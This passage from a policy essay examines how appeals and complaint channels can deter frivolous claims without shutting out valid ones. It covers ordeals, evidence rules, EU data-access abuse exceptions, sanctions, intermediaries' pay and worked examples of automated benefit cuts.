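Economists call a deliberately inconvenient requirement an *ordeal*. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that ordeals can help aid reach the people who need it most. A well-paid person won't queue for three hours to get a small benefit, but someone with no other income will. Eyal and Herlitz, introducing a set of articles on the ethics of ordeals, give an example in which one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces wellbeing by 11 units deters only the second.

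An ordeal therefore sorts people by how much they want something, even though an appeals channel needs to identify who is right. The man who owes the hospital bill may want it off his report as badly as the nurse does.

Even in benefits programs, hurdles can deter people with valid claims. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied closures of US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients by 16%. If 400 of 1,000 applicants had qualified before a closure, 336 of 900 would qualify afterward, so successful claims would fall by 16% and unsuccessful ones by 6%. Some of the missing recipients may have applied anyway and failed because nobody helped them with the form. The effects were largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

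When local offices closed, congestion at neighbouring offices seems to have deterred disability claims more than longer journeys or missing information did, according to Deshpande and Li. Large numbers of bad appeals could likewise deter honest filers by making them wait longer, even if nobody has made filing harder on purpose. Disability claims aren't appeals, though, and losing a local office is a much bigger hurdle than three extra web pages.

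In their appendix, Deshpande and Li show that the theory behind ordeals can also give the opposite result. A queue most burdens well-paid people, whose time is worth more, but a form that takes hard thinking most burdens people who find forms difficult. Chatbots can now do that thinking for the people who use them, so a longer form does little to deter a credit-repair firm with good software but is a serious obstacle for a widow filling it in by hand.

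### What a filer has to prove

Identity checks stop people from filing in a stranger's name, but not from lying about their own debts.

A good evidence rule requires something that a wronged person already has and a liar would need to forge. The nurse's letter from the billing office qualifies, but a letter showing her full account number would not, because the account was never hers. When the decider can get the proof more easily than the filer, the decider should get it. The collector can compare two birth dates in a minute, while the nurse would struggle to prove that she has never been a patient somewhere.

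Requiring people to appeal to the original decider first gives it a chance to fix the mistake cheaply, but some people give up at each extra step. Medicare Advantage avoids most of this dropout by making the second step automatic. The CFPB could do the same by letting people file one complaint that goes to the credit bureau as a dispute and returns to the CFPB automatically if the credit bureau hasn't resolved it after 45 days.

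### Legal grounds for refusing a request

Every channel also needs a ground for declining to review an appeal. A US credit bureau can drop a single dispute as frivolous, but a platform in the EU must establish a pattern of frivolous complaints and warn the person before it can suspend the handling of their complaints. The EU rule protects the person better until the suspension starts. The platform can then ignore everything they send, including a valid complaint, while a bureau must still judge each dispute separately.

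The GDPR's exception for "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, in Article 12, covers requests to see personal data, correct it or contest an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice clarified the meaning of "excessive" in March 2026. An Austrian man had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and less than two weeks later asked what data it held on him. The company refused, and he sought damages. It argued that he was known for doing this and only wanted compensation, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

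The court held that a company may refuse even a person's first request as excessive, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports. According to HSF Kramer, another law firm, the person's intent matters more than the number of requests, but the company has to prove that intent. Relevant circumstances include how soon the person made the request after handing over the data. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen expects few companies to meet this standard in practice.

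An intent test makes sense for access requests because they can't be false. Anyone may ask to see their own data, so only motive separates abuse from ordinary use. But an appeal contains a claim that can be right or wrong, so motive shouldn't decide it. If a man disputes a debt purely to provoke a refusal and sue, and the debt isn't his, the credit bureau should still delete it.

People often need to request their file before they can find the error to appeal. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies could refuse or charge when someone uses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and that they would have to prove abuse only to a "reasonable level". This arguably covers a refused borrower who wants her file to help her win the loan. EDRi (2026) objected that companies could use claims of abuse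 to refuse, delay or charge for access.

Some member states also wanted to let companies refuse requests they had "reasonable grounds to believe" were abusive. In June the Council's presidency argued against this in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), because it would affect people's rights, depart from the court's ruling and cause more disputes about refusals. Suppose a company receives 1,000 suspicious requests, 600 of them abusive. If suspicion is enough, it can refuse all 1,000, including 400 honest ones. If it has to prove abuse in each case, it can refuse only those for which it has evidence.

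A June draft mandate from the Council of the EU (2026) would require the company to show that the person intended abuse, and it extends the same idea to complaints that people bring to data protection authorities. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' final position. The wording may still change in talks with Parliament.

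Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), has suggested making access free only once every two years. The main attraction of such a rule is that companies could apply it without judging anyone's motives. But people would also have to pay if the first answer they received was incomplete, or if they wanted to check that a promised correction had been made.

### Penalties for losing and for lying

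Unlike YouTube's strikes, a penalty for lying spares honest people who misjudge their chances, but somebody has to prove the lie. As a middle ground, Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows sanctions for baseless filings. From 1983 to 1993, judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation, and parties spent a lot of money fighting over the sanctions themselves. Since 1993, sanctions have been optional, and a party who wants one must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the filing.

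That waiting period would suit many appeals channels. A bureau could send the man a copy of his signed hospital admission form and let him withdraw his dispute without penalty. Someone who had honestly forgotten a debt would probably do so. A person who keeps disputing it after seeing the form either has better evidence or is lying, and a penalty is easier to justify at that point. But anyone can bluff, look at the evidence and back out, so the rule deters bluffing only if the bluffer gains nothing in the meantime.

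A limit on repeat filers should likewise count only the appeals that a reviewer read and found baseless, not the letters received.

### Who sends the money

Lawmakers have limited intermediaries' pay in both the US and the Netherlands, with very different results. Dutch municipalities paid the cost awards, so parliament could cut them, and agents eventually filed far fewer objections. American clients pay credit-repair firms by card, so the ban on advance fees depends on firms obeying it or on the government suing them years later. Requiring payment processors to hold a credit-repair fee until the client's report showed a lasting result would give the US more of the control over payment that the Dutch had.

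Conditions on provisional relief depend on whether someone can hold the disputed benefit until the appeal is decided. YouTube can hold disputed advertising revenue because it already has the money. A credit bureau can't hold a car loan that a lender granted while a false identity-theft block was in place. Where nobody can hold the benefit, the remaining choices are to check the claim before granting relief or to shorten the wait for a decision.

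### Four facts that guide the choice

The most important factor is whether anyone can check the truth, because that determines how far apart the two values of q can be. A hospital debt has an admission record behind it, so a bureau that paid for the check could keep filing free and punish proven lies. By contrast, the value of a house is a range, and two good doctors can disagree about whether a patient needs a nursing facility. Penalties are unfair in such cases because an honest person can easily lose. A city could instead use a tolerance band, leaving any valuation within 5% of the reviewer's estimate unchanged. This would discourage appeals over trivial differences, though small errors would remain.

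When a filer benefits from delay, accurate review isn't enough to deter abuse, as the false identity-theft claim showed. Fast checks help, as does holding the benefit during review or recovering it afterward. Deciders can also benefit from delay. An insurer saves money while a patient waits for a nursing facility, and a platform that bans an account for a week may never have to defend the ban. In those cases, deadlines for the decider matter more than hurdles for the filer.

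Intermediaries can profit from filing many appeals, which is a reason to limit their pay. But insurers and credit bureaus save money when few people appeal, so a hurdle that halves appeals looks like a success to them whether it removes valid appeals or frivolous ones. An outsider should therefore decide whether the hurdle is needed.

An organization that reviews appeals against its own decisions also decides who counts as an abuser. It should have to prove abuse and issue a receipt before any filter runs, and an outsider should audit a random sample of the appeals the filter rejects. Independent review corrects errors only if the organization has to follow the reviewer's decisions, as Meta's record with the European dispute bodies illustrates.

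### An automated benefit cut

Suppose a city pays a cleaner $600 a month towards her rent. Software checks recipients against employers' wage reports and stops payments to those who appear to earn too much. It stops hers because an employer typed in the wrong identity number and credited her with another woman's wages. In the same month it stops payments to a man who hid a second job. It stops 1,000 people's payments in all, 100 of them by mistake, and an appeal takes three months.

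The city can easily check whether the cleaner worked for the employer, because the employer knows which bank account it paid. One query settles most cases, so the city doesn't need a fee or a long form. The cleaner should only have to tick a box to state that she has never worked there. The city should send the query before it stops a payment, which would prevent most of the 100 mistakes and leave the harder cases for appeals, such as those where the employer doesn't reply.

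Long waits make appeals profitable even for people who can't win. The cleaner could lose her flat in three months without payments, so the city should keep paying her during her appeal. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the government ends their payments. But the man who denies having a job would get the same $1,800 over those three months. If half of those who lose never repay it, his appeal is worth $900 on average even though he can't win. If all 900 people in his position file, the city loses $810,000. Answering within a week would cut the loss to about $63,000 and give the cleaner her answer sooner. The city could then show the man the bank record and let him withdraw, and fine him if he keeps denying the job and can't explain the record.

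No intermediary profits from these appeals yet, but the city saves money when wronged people don't file. If 60 of the 100 wronged people give up, the city keeps $36,000 a month that it owes them, and its appeal statistics won't show the error. An outside auditor should therefore review a sample of the cuts that nobody contested. Because the city reviews its own decisions, every cut it upholds should go automatically to an independent tribunal, which should check the bank record as well as the wage report.

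Suppose the software cuts a disabled man's home care from 30 hours a week to 20. No record shows the right number, so the city has nothing to query and no lie to punish. If he keeps his 30 hours during the appeal, the city can't take back the extra care afterward, so even honest appellants gain from delay. The best tool left is a prompt visit from an outside nurse who hasn't seen the software's figure, with no second appeal until his condition changes or he has new evidence. If 1,000 people appeal, visits at $150 each cost $150,000. Ten disputed hours a week per person, at $30 an hour, cost the city $300,000 for each week those people wait.
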